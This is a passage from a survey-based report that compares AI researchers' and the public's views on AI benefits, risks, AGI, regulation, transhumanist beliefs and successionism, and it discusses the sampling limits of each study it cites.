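Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would increase the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about how severe the harm would be. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill so many people. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

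The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel forecast benefits from rapid progress including a ten-year increase in life expectancy, which would advance the transhumanist hope for longer lives. The panel also linked rapid progress to a fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe this century.

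## Surveys comparing researchers with the public

Katja Grace's surveys show what AI researchers expect, but not whether those expectations differ from the public's. In three other surveys, experts and members of the public answered similar questions, and in a fourth, researchers answered questions about their priorities. The results suggest that researchers are far more hopeful about AI than the public, but share many of the same worries.

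### Who answered

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, from University College London (UCL). It defines an AI researcher as anyone who had recently co-written a paper in one of four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal. This includes engineers who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team found 165,226 such people, invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries.

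The response rate was 7.6 per cent, about half of Grace's. That figure seems to include everyone who started the questionnaire, since the 4,260 people in the analysis were only 4.3 per cent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. The invitation came from a department that studies science and society, so it may have appealed most to researchers who already thought about AI's social effects. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results provide little evidence about staff at the leading AI companies.

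Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, covers a broader group of experts. Between August and October 2024, the polling organisation surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. All lived in the United States and said their work or research related to AI, but some of the conferences were about business, policy or ethics. Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. The public results therefore represent the country reasonably well, but the expert results represent only the experts who replied.

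### The gap in hope

In the UCL survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 57 per cent of the British public said the same. Nine per cent of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers doubted that AI could improve people's lives at all, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

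The 87 per cent includes many people who are not clearly optimists. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54 per cent of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 33 per cent thought the two were roughly equal. The comparison is also rough because the researchers came from around the world, while the public sample came from one country and was surveyed a year earlier. Nationality probably doesn't explain the gap, however, since O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest.

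Pew's results for a single country show a similar pattern:

| Opinion | Experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
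| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |

Several explanations fit these numbers. Experts may know more about what AI can do, they may have entered the field because they were already hopeful, or they may view AI favorably because it pays their salaries. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. The public was also less certain than the experts, with a third unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally.

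Experts also disagreed among themselves, most visibly by gender. Among Pew's experts, 63 per cent of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of women. The gap was much smaller among the public, where 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women expected a positive effect. Female experts were still three times as likely to expect one as women in the general public. Part of the gap among experts could reflect the breadth of Pew's sample, if women were more common at the conferences on ethics and society than at the technical ones.

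These figures are getting old. The UCL survey closed before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came into wide use. Nobody seems to have replaced Pew's comparison. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still relied on it.

### Different expectations or different values?

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, offer some evidence on why experts are more positive. They compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. However, the data come from early 2023, according to Petrova (2026) in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

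Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The scenarios ranged from driving cars to destroying humanity. Participants rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The averages were:

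| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts were more positive than the public, but their average for overall value was still slightly below zero. The averages depend on which scenarios the team chose, and many were unpleasant, so the negative average does not show that experts are pessimists. The differences between the groups are more informative.

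Brauner and colleagues then worked out how strongly each person's view of the risks and benefits predicted their overall rating. The best-fitting formulas were:

- experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

An extra 50 points of perceived risk lowers an expert's overall rating by about 10 points and a layperson's by about 18. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight, which seems like a difference in values.

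But this difference explains almost none of the gap between the two averages. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' formula gives −20, the same as the public's own rating. Experts were more positive because they saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Their optimism therefore seems to come more from what they expect of AI than from a greater willingness to accept danger, though people's values also influence what they count as a benefit.

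Members of the public who saw large benefits in AI usually saw small risks, but this link was weaker among experts. The correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions and 0 that they were unrelated. Perceived benefit could account for about 41 per cent of the variation in perceived risk among the public, but only 9 per cent among experts. An expert's optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous that expert thinks it is. The link may be weaker among experts partly because of noise, since their answers varied more from one scenario to another.

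The expert sample has limits. The team contacted about 450 researchers through its own networks and published email addresses, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Seventy-seven of the 119 experts were from Germany, and half had five or fewer publications. Each expert rated only 15 scenarios, so the average for each scenario rests on about 25 experts and is imprecise.

### What researchers worry about

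Researchers and the public agree much more closely about harms. When the UCL team asked how AI might make people's lives worse, researchers most often selected misinformation (77 per cent), the use of personal data without consent (65 per cent) and cybercrime (59 per cent). The British public had picked the same top three. In fourth place, researchers put reduced social interaction and the public put worse customer service. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups' opinions to differ markedly, and were surprised by how similar these answers were.

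A list of options can influence people's answers, so the team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 answers. After software failed to sort them usefully, one researcher read a tenth of them and drafted a set of categories. The team revised these and sorted every answer into one or more of 51 categories, up to a maximum of three. A selection shows how widely the worries were spread:

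| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI, whether maliciously, carelessly or too much. One respondent dismissed the idea of a superintelligent machine going rogue and instead feared what people would do with "way more 'stupid' AI". These answers treat the technology as neutral and its users as the source of danger. Smaller groups of respondents blamed the technology or its makers, citing unreliable performance, the profit motive or the power of a few companies.

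Eight per cent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. Almost all researchers thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women felt this more strongly.

Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7 per cent compared with 4 per cent) and jobs (9 per cent compared with 7 per cent), and almost no company researchers named environmental harm. With 51 categories to compare, a few small differences will appear by chance, and the difference on jobs could be one of them. The differences on hype and environmental harm are unlikely to be due to chance.

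Company researchers were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This might reflect loyalty to their employers, closer knowledge of the products, or the kind of person who takes a job in industry. But about 3 per cent of researchers in each sector named existential risk, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, the UCL team member who did most of the sorting.

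### Three per cent and 5 per cent

Karanam answers the question in the article's title with "Our survey suggests not". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave AI at least a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different questions.

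A researcher might see a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and be certain that people are already using it to spread lies. Asked for the probability of extinction, she says 5 per cent. Asked for her main worry, she may well say misinformation, because it is happening now and she can see its effects. If Brauner's team asks whether AI will destroy humanity within ten years, she says it won't, because she thinks that is at least 95 per cent likely. Her answers are consistent, but people could use each one to support a different conclusion about how researchers see AI risk.

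The experts in Brauner's study did firmly reject that scenario, rating its likelihood at −76 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with −20 among the public. They were less sure about AI escaping human control, which they rated at −24, while the public thought it more likely than not, at +18. A rating of −76 does not show whether a researcher sees no chance of extinction or a small one, and even a worried researcher might expect to be safe over ten years.

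The 3 per cent figure counts only respondents who put existential risk first when answering the open question, so it does not mean that the other 97 per cent dismiss that risk. Similarly, the 5 per cent figure does not mean that half the field is preoccupied with extinction. Grace's respondents, like the UCL respondents, were more concerned about false information.

The UCL figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. "Existential risk" was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent), "safety" (1.6 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and people are not ready for it. Together the five categories come to as much as 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers were counted more than once. That would put fears about advanced AI slightly ahead of malicious use, the largest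 single category, but still well below the combined total for worries about how people use AI, the main group that O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise.

Some of the vaguer answers may also reflect fears of large disasters. Karanam notes that few of the people who named misuse described a specific case. Someone who wrote only that AI could fall into the wrong hands might have been thinking of fraud or an engineered pandemic.

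Differences between the samples could also explain part of the contrast, since Grace surveyed authors from a few leading conferences and the UCL team sampled more widely. Asking the same people both questions would be the cleanest test. For now, the two results together suggest that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously without treating it as the most pressing problem.

### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

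In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed, and 25 per cent chose neither. The team did not define AGI or mention a date, so those who agreed might have had very different machines in mind, and dates centuries apart.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should develop as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew adds that they were also more likely to see greater benefits than risks. Yet 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. (The overall totals suggest that these percentages apply to each worry separately.) People who doubted AGI were more likely to name hype (10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of believers).

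The pattern resembles Grace's finding that hope and fear often occur in the same person, but the UCL figures do not show that the believers who wanted speed were the ones who worried. Around nine in ten believers named some other worry. The published percentages would look the same if the believers included one large group that is eager for AGI and a much smaller one that dreads it. The word "inevitable" is also ambiguous, since a person may agree because AGI seems technically achievable or because nobody seems able to stop it.

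O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. The answers to the open question support this conclusion, but half of the same researchers consider AGI inevitable, which fits the conclusion less well unless they think AGI would be fairly ordinary too.

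### Rules, priorities and pauses

Optimism has not made experts hostile to regulation. In the Pew survey, 56 per cent of experts worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. About six in ten of the public agreed, so the two groups differed much less on regulation than on AI's effects. Since 56 per cent of experts also expected AI to be good for the country, at least 12 per cent held both views, and the overlap is probably much larger.

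Fifty-three per cent of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Sixty per cent of university experts distrusted companies on this point, compared with 39 per cent of experts who worked for one. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so company experts were not more trusting in general.

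The UCL researchers were similarly willing to accept limits on their field. Two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and a majority thought industry has too much influence over research priorities. Forty-seven per cent of academics and 43 per cent of company researchers wanted AI companies to train their models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. This would seriously constrain the companies, which have relied on enormous amounts of material from the internet.

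A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, asked about the pursuit of AGI itself. Of its 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. Asked to choose, 77 per cent gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly, as O'Donovan and colleagues note in their review of earlier surveys. The question made caution easy to choose, because hardly anyone would defend an unacceptable balance, and many people trying to build AGI would say they are aiming for an acceptable one.

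According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits before AGI and still rejected a pause. Some of them may have had practical objections, as RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) indicates that some who did not support a halt thought nobody could enforce one. Eighty-two per cent thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control, a position that few accelerationists would accept.

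Doubts about current methods may have made a pause seem less urgent. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and people who see no immediate danger have little reason to support a pause. They responded before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, and might now answer both questions differently.

The survey also let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. In the part on ethics and safety, 72 per cent supported technical research as a way to make AI safer, 74 per cent supported education and 61 per cent supported regulation. Almost all the percentages in that part correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that only about a third of the 475 respondents answered it, presumably those most interested in safety.

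In a summary quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, the AAAI panel calls the community's approach "cautious yet forward-moving". That fairly describes people who support most safety measures but not a halt.

### Is the typical researcher a techno-optimist?

A small majority of researchers are techno-optimists in the everyday sense, at least about AI. In the UCL survey, 54 per cent expected more good than harm, and 56 per cent of Pew's experts expected a positive effect overall. Most of the rest were undecided or saw a balance, and few were pessimists. None of the four surveys asked about technology as a whole, and a computer scientist might expect much from AI but little from nuclear power or genetic engineering.

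These percentages also don't measure how much benefit researchers expect from AI. Someone who thinks that AI's benefits slightly exceed its risks would count towards the 54 per cent without being nearly as optimistic as Marc Andreessen is in his manifesto. In another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, twice the share who were simply positive.

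The label fits badly if it also implies a wish for rapid development. Only 29 per cent of the UCL respondents agreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible, while four in ten disagreed. So at least 46 per cent of those who saw more benefits than risks did not endorse this. Those who disagreed did not necessarily want a slowdown, since some may have been content with the current pace or even liked the idea of a slightly faster one. But the result does distinguish the typical researcher from effective accelerationists.

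*Visions, values, voices* (2025), a fuller report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. They were less keen to share decisions about research, and preferred to involve the public once a technology is in use rather than while scientists are still choosing what to build. Asked for their single greatest worry, only 1 per cent said that progress might slow down, which is what troubles accelerationists most, while more than three times as many named existential risk.

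## Survey evidence on transhumanist beliefs

No published survey appears to show how many AI researchers hold transhumanist views. Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample whether they would welcome greatly increased intelligence, much longer lives or uploaded minds, or accept AI as humanity's replacement. Any percentage for transhumanism or successionism in the field is therefore a guess, or an inference from a question about something else. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, for example, may not want to live for 300 years or see machines replace humanity.

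Katja Grace's 2023 survey with Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues used human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A researcher who thought conscious machines would be worthy successors to humanity therefore had no obvious way to express that view, so the survey does not fill the gap in evidence about transhumanist beliefs.

### What a survey would need to ask

The World Transhumanist Association provides a starting point. More than 1,100 people responded to surveys of its members in 2004 and 2005. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, lists the ten beliefs they shared most widely:

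| Belief, in brief | Members who agreed |
|---|---|
| People have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities | 95% |
| Being open to new technology works better than trying to ban it | 94% |
| Human progress comes from human accomplishment, not divine intervention | 93% |
| It would be good if people could become many times more intelligent | 92% |
| Life's meaning comes from human responsibility and opportunity, not divine revelation | 86% |
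| Women should have the right to end a pregnancy | 83% |
| Ethics should promote the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones | 81% |
| It would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer | 80% |
| I would consider uploading my mind if I could not otherwise continue as a conscious person | 78% |
| Parents should be able to have children through cloning once it is safe | 76% |

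Hughes suggests that anyone who agrees with at least half of these is probably a transhumanist, a test that 96 per cent of the respondents passed. That figure shows that the test recognises members of a transhumanist association, but not how many other people would pass. A secular supporter of abortion rights who likes new technology and cares about all sentient beings could agree with five of the statements without wanting to change human nature. Many AI researchers probably fit that description, so the test could mislabel them as transhumanists.

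A survey of AI researchers would do better to leave out religion and abortion and ask several questions about enhancement. Even among the association's members, a fifth did not agree that living for hundreds of years would be good, and slightly more would not consider uploading their minds. Researchers might also favour one change and reject another. The survey should ask whether each change would be good as well as whether it is likely. It should also distinguish wanting an enhancement for oneself from allowing it for others, since many people who would never upload their own minds might see no reason to forbid it.

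Surveys need separate questions about AI replacing humanity. "Should AI succeed humanity?" would be too vague, because respondents might imagine people choosing to merge with machines, humanity dying out peacefully over many centuries, or AI killing everyone next year. It would be better to describe one of these outcomes, specify whether the machines are conscious, and have respondents rate the result as good, acceptable or bad.

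The same questionnaire would have to cover perceived risk, support for safety measures and willingness to slow down. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the transhumanists among the respondents were more or less cautious than their colleagues.

Members of the public and scientists in other fields should be asked the same questions, to show whether AI researchers are unusual. If AI researchers favoured mind uploading more than the public does, the reason might be that fewer of them are religious. Hughes cites a pilot survey of 430 people by the sociologist William Bainbridge, in which a third of atheists and agnostics supported the idea of scanning and uploading minds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God. About a hundred of the 430 were transhumanists, so the figures do not represent any wider population.

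Surveys can also easily overstate rare opinions. If 20 of 2,000 respondents (1 per cent) really would welcome replacement by AI, another 20 who misread the question or answered as a joke would double the apparent total.

### Moral standing for machines

The closest existing survey questions are about the moral standing of AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare people should care about. Fifty-seven per cent agreed, 21 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent were neutral.

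This idea has a historical link to transhumanism. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 advocated the well-being of all sentience, including any in "artificial intellects". It also reports that 70 per cent of World Transhumanist Association members supported human rights for robots that think and feel like people and pose no threat to them. Most transhumanists would therefore probably agree with Field's statement.

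But many people who aren't transhumanists would agree with the statement too. Someone who cares about animals because they can suffer has the same reason to care about a machine that can suffer, even if they don't want to live longer or become cleverer. Concern for machines can even be a reason not to build them. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global moratorium on work that might create artificial suffering. And a transhumanist who thinks that only living brains can feel anything would reject the statement.

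Field found that answers to this question had little relation to the experts' other beliefs, including their beliefs about risk. So even if agreement indicated transhumanism, it would do little to predict attitudes to safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 4.29 among safety researchers, 3.29 among academics and 3.21 among industry professionals, although Field describes support as similar across professions. The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of only seven people, so chance could account for much of the gap. If the gap is real, the experts most worried about catastrophe were also the most willing to grant AI moral standing.

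Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked about machine minds in much more detail for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, comparing 582 AI researchers with 825 US adults in May 2024. They emailed researchers without revealing the topic beyond its connection to AI, and 6.2 per cent of those who received the invitation took part. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. All of them estimated the chance that it would never exist. The median answers were:

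| AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

These forecasts help explain why a majority of Field's experts agreed that some AIs may be moral patients. Many AI researchers think a machine capable of feeling will probably exist this century, and agreeing with his statement required accepting only a possibility. Researchers who expect such a machine do not necessarily want one, and even those who do may not want to become one.

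Respondents also considered what responsibilities and rights an AI system should have if they were confident that it had subjective experience. A strong majority of both groups thought it should have responsibilities, such as being honest and accountable for its actions. More respondents agreed than disagreed that it should have some protections, such as respect and protection by the law. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, to political rights such as voting, and to what Dreksler's team called computing rights, which included access to energy and self-development. Computing rights had the support of 35 per cent of researchers and 49 per cent of the public.

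Someone who wanted machines to succeed humanity would presumably want them to have energy and the freedom to develop. Researchers' low support for these rights is therefore some evidence that successionism is not the usual view in the field. The evidence is indirect, because a researcher might deny such rights to the first sentient machines but still hope that much better ones will eventually take over, or might support computing rights out of kindness while expecting people to remain in charge.

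Researchers were less likely than the public to agree that developers should never build such machines (17 per cent compared with 41 per cent). However, scientists often resist bans on research, and a person can oppose this ban without wanting to be replaced.

### "What it means to be human"

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) includes one question close to transhumanism. Bao asked AI scientists in the United States how likely AI was to "change what it means to be human". On a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), they averaged 3.8, between "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The US public had averaged 4.1 in 2020. The gap is small compared with the spread of answers within each group, and it is no evidence that scientists expected this change more than the public did.

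Answers to the question are forecasts, so they cannot identify transhumanists. Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines, could answer 7, but so could someone who dreads it. A transhumanist who expects enhancement to come from biotechnology, with AI remaining an office tool, might answer 2. The phrase is also vague enough to cover changes in work or friendship that have nothing to do with enhancement.

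Bao listed the question among AI's possible risks but left it out of the later analysis because the answers were related to both the expected benefits of AI and the risks. The answers may have been related to both because some scientists saw the change as a danger and others as an improvement. The scientists also disagreed more about this effect than about any of the other nine on Bao's list. A follow-up question on whether the change would be welcome could have revealed much more about transhumanism than the forecast did.

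### Programmers among transhumanists

Surveys of declared transhumanists give the impression that many people in computing are transhumanists. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports a survey for the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, which drew 818 responses in nine days. The largest occupational group was computers and mathematics, at 27.8 per cent, more than twice the share of the next largest, arts, design, entertainment and sports. In the 2010s, surveys of readers of the rationalist website LessWrong also found that computing was the most common occupation.

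The Terasem survey did not sample transhumanists at random. Well-known futurists announced it to thousands of followers on social media, and a website made it a featured article. An editor declined to link to it, citing concerns about privacy and the survey's methods. Ninety per cent of respondents were men, and more than half were under 30. People who spent a lot of time in online technology circles were more likely to hear about the survey, which would raise the share of programmers.

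Even a perfect sample of transhumanists could not show how common transhumanism is among programmers. Imagine a country with a million programmers, where 30 per cent of transhumanists write software for a living. The share of programmers who are transhumanists depends on how many transhumanists there are:

| | Transhumanism is rare | Transhumanism is common |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists in the country | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
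| Transhumanists who are programmers (30%) | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| All programmers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of programmers who are transhumanists | 0.3% | 30% |

The share of programmers who are transhumanists can be calculated by multiplying the share of transhumanists who are programmers by the number of transhumanists, then dividing by the number of programmers. For the same survey result and number of programmers, a hundredfold difference in the number of transhumanists would mean a hundredfold difference in the share among programmers. Nobody has a reliable count of transhumanists, and any count would depend heavily on the definition.

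The 30 per cent figure is still informative. If programmers made up only 3 per cent of the country's workers, they would be much more likely than other workers to be transhumanists. But where transhumanism is rare, 997 out of 1,000 programmers would still not be transhumanists. AI researchers are a small and unusual part of the computing workforce, so the share of them who are transhumanists could be higher or lower than the share among programmers in general.

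These surveys are better evidence of what transhumanists expect, and the results are mixed. When Pellissier's respondents chose a prediction for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5 per cent picked accelerating progress followed by a Singularity, and fewer than 4 per cent picked human extinction. Yet almost a third of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association survey predicted that new technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008) concluded in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that many members seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm. That reading is possible, but "cataclysmic" can also describe an upheaval that turns out well, and people who expect a dangerous transition may join such a group to help make the transition safer.

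### Guesses about successionism

A few people who know the AI industry well have estimated how many of its members would accept human replacement. The most specific numbers come from an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on the risk of losing control of AI since 2012. In 2024 the researcher guessed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps up to 10 per cent, would be willing to cause human extinction to achieve other goals.

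The estimate is based on the researcher's conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom said that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. That is far more evidence than most people have, but the researcher did not choose the colleagues at random or ask them a standard question. People with shocking views may be more eager to discuss them with someone who studies extinction, and listeners remember such conversations better than dull ones. But others who hold these views may keep quiet because they fear the reaction.

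The 10 per cent figure also combines people with very different motives. The researcher's account of successionism covers transhumanists who would sacrifice humanity for a better successor, people who regard AI systems as humanity's children, misanthropes, and people so fixed on their own short-term goals that they disregard the consequences. Only some of these people are transhumanists, and the figure excludes transhumanists who want to cure ageing and keep humanity going, so it is not an upper limit for transhumanism among AI developers.

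The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. On a podcast Qureshi hosted in June 2026, she said that some prominent people in AI did not care whether humans stayed in control, or even preferred that AI take over. One of them told her at a conference that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. Another was more interested in what AI systems would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year.

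Sun did not think these views were common inside the companies, and she gave no percentage. She agreed to protect her sources, so nobody else can check who they were or whether they meant what they said. The second man's remark also shows curiosity about machines more clearly than a wish for humanity to end.

David A. Price reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay for *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Landymore's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Price used the name "cheerful apocalyptics" for technology figures who would release advanced artificial life even if it surpassed humanity. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price called this "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. He first came across it in his feed on X, where extreme opinions attract more attention than moderate ones.

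Sun and Price both regard successionism as a minority view, and the Berkeley researcher's upper figure is consistent with that. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three relied on the people they happened to meet or read. None of them sampled the much larger population of researchers who work in universities or on narrow technical problems. Robert Geraci found in his fieldwork that many people in this population had never discussed Moravec's ideas.

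Sun's concern does not depend on successionism being common. She argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect everyone. She also thinks safety policy is harder to advance when influential people do not accept that humans should stay in control. A survey of the whole field could show how rare that attitude is, but it would give a founder who directs billions of dollars the same weight as a first-year doctoral student.

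## Studies of whether political and scientific values predict views of AI risk

No published survey has measured AI researchers' transhumanist beliefs, but one large study has compared their political and scientific values with their views of AI. For a 2022 dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Bao surveyed AI scientists in the United States about how they expected AI to affect society. Their values weakly predicted both the risks and the benefits they saw.

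### Whom Bao surveyed and what the questions covered

Bao defined an AI scientist as someone at a US institution who had been the corresponding author of an AI paper between 2010 and 2020. In March and April 2022 Bao emailed 29,655 of them, and 2,352 (8 per cent) completed at least four-fifths of the survey. Bao then excluded respondents from the arts and humanities and those who said their work was unrelated to AI, which left 2,199.

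About half of the respondents worked in computer and information science, and many of the others applied AI to engineering, medicine or biology. Only about one in six worked in industry, so the results are weak evidence of opinion inside the leading AI companies. To look for bias, Bao compared people who answered the first email with those who answered only after reminders, since late repliers may resemble people who never reply. The two groups were similar in age and gender, but Bao does not report whether their politics were similar.

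The survey measured three kinds of values:

- **Political ideology.** Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), once for economic issues and once for social issues.
- **Deference to scientific authority.** This is the belief that scientists should make decisions about science without much interference. Bao measured it by agreement with the statement "Scientists know best what is good for the public".
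- **Belief in science as a way of knowing.** Bao averaged agreement with two statements, that science is the best way to understand the world and that it is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge.

Deference was hard to measure. Bao had planned to combine three statements that people tend to answer consistently in surveys of the public, but scientists who agreed with one often disagreed with another, so Bao kept only one. Scientists may have understood the statements differently because they were about scientists. On average, they slightly disagreed that scientists know best (2.5 out of 5) but strongly endorsed science as a way of knowing (4.1).

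Belief in science is the closest of these measures to techno-optimism, but it is a different belief. A nuclear physicist can regard science as the best route to knowledge and also think nuclear weapons have made the world worse.

Respondents then rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao's main analysis used four benefits (a stronger US economy, greater national security, better health and help in fighting terrorism) and four risks (greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and the loss of jobs to automation). Bao left out a question about AI changing "what it means to be human", and no question covered human enhancement, extinction or loss of control over AI. "Perceived risk" in this study therefore means expected social and political harm, and someone very afraid of superintelligence might score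 low on it.

### A left-leaning field

AI scientists in the United States lean left, especially on social issues. Bao's respondents averaged 2.2 on the social scale and 2.6 on the economic one, where 3 means moderate.

The survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* produced a similar picture in May 2024. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right):

| Position | AI researchers | US public |
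|---|---|---|
| Left of centre (0–4) | 70% | 44% |
| Centre (5) | 14% | 18% |
| Right of centre (6–10) | 16% | 37% |

About a fifth of the researchers in that survey did not state a position, and they may have differed from the rest. Both surveys also rely on how people describe themselves rather than on evidence of what they do, such as records of political donations.

A single left–right scale cannot identify libertarians, who tend to be conservative on economic issues and liberal on social ones. This matters here because the Extropians combined enthusiasm for self-transformation with distrust of regulators. Bao's separate economic and social scales could identify libertarians, but the dissertation does not report how many there were.

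### Five groups of scientists

Bao reduced each seven-point answer to one of three levels (unlikely, somewhat likely, and likely or certain), then used latent class analysis to group respondents by the risks and benefits they saw. Bao compared solutions with different numbers of groups and chose five, partly because those groups made theoretical sense. Five groups also gave the best score on a statistic that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity.

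The largest group, 41 per cent of respondents, was *ambivalent*, meaning that they saw both high benefits and high risks. The *supportive* group (23 per cent) saw high benefits and lower risks, and the *sceptical* group (21 per cent) saw high risks and lower benefits. The remaining scientists were *ambiguous-leaning* (9 per cent), with middling ratings for both, or *indifferent-leaning* (6 per cent), with low to middling ratings.

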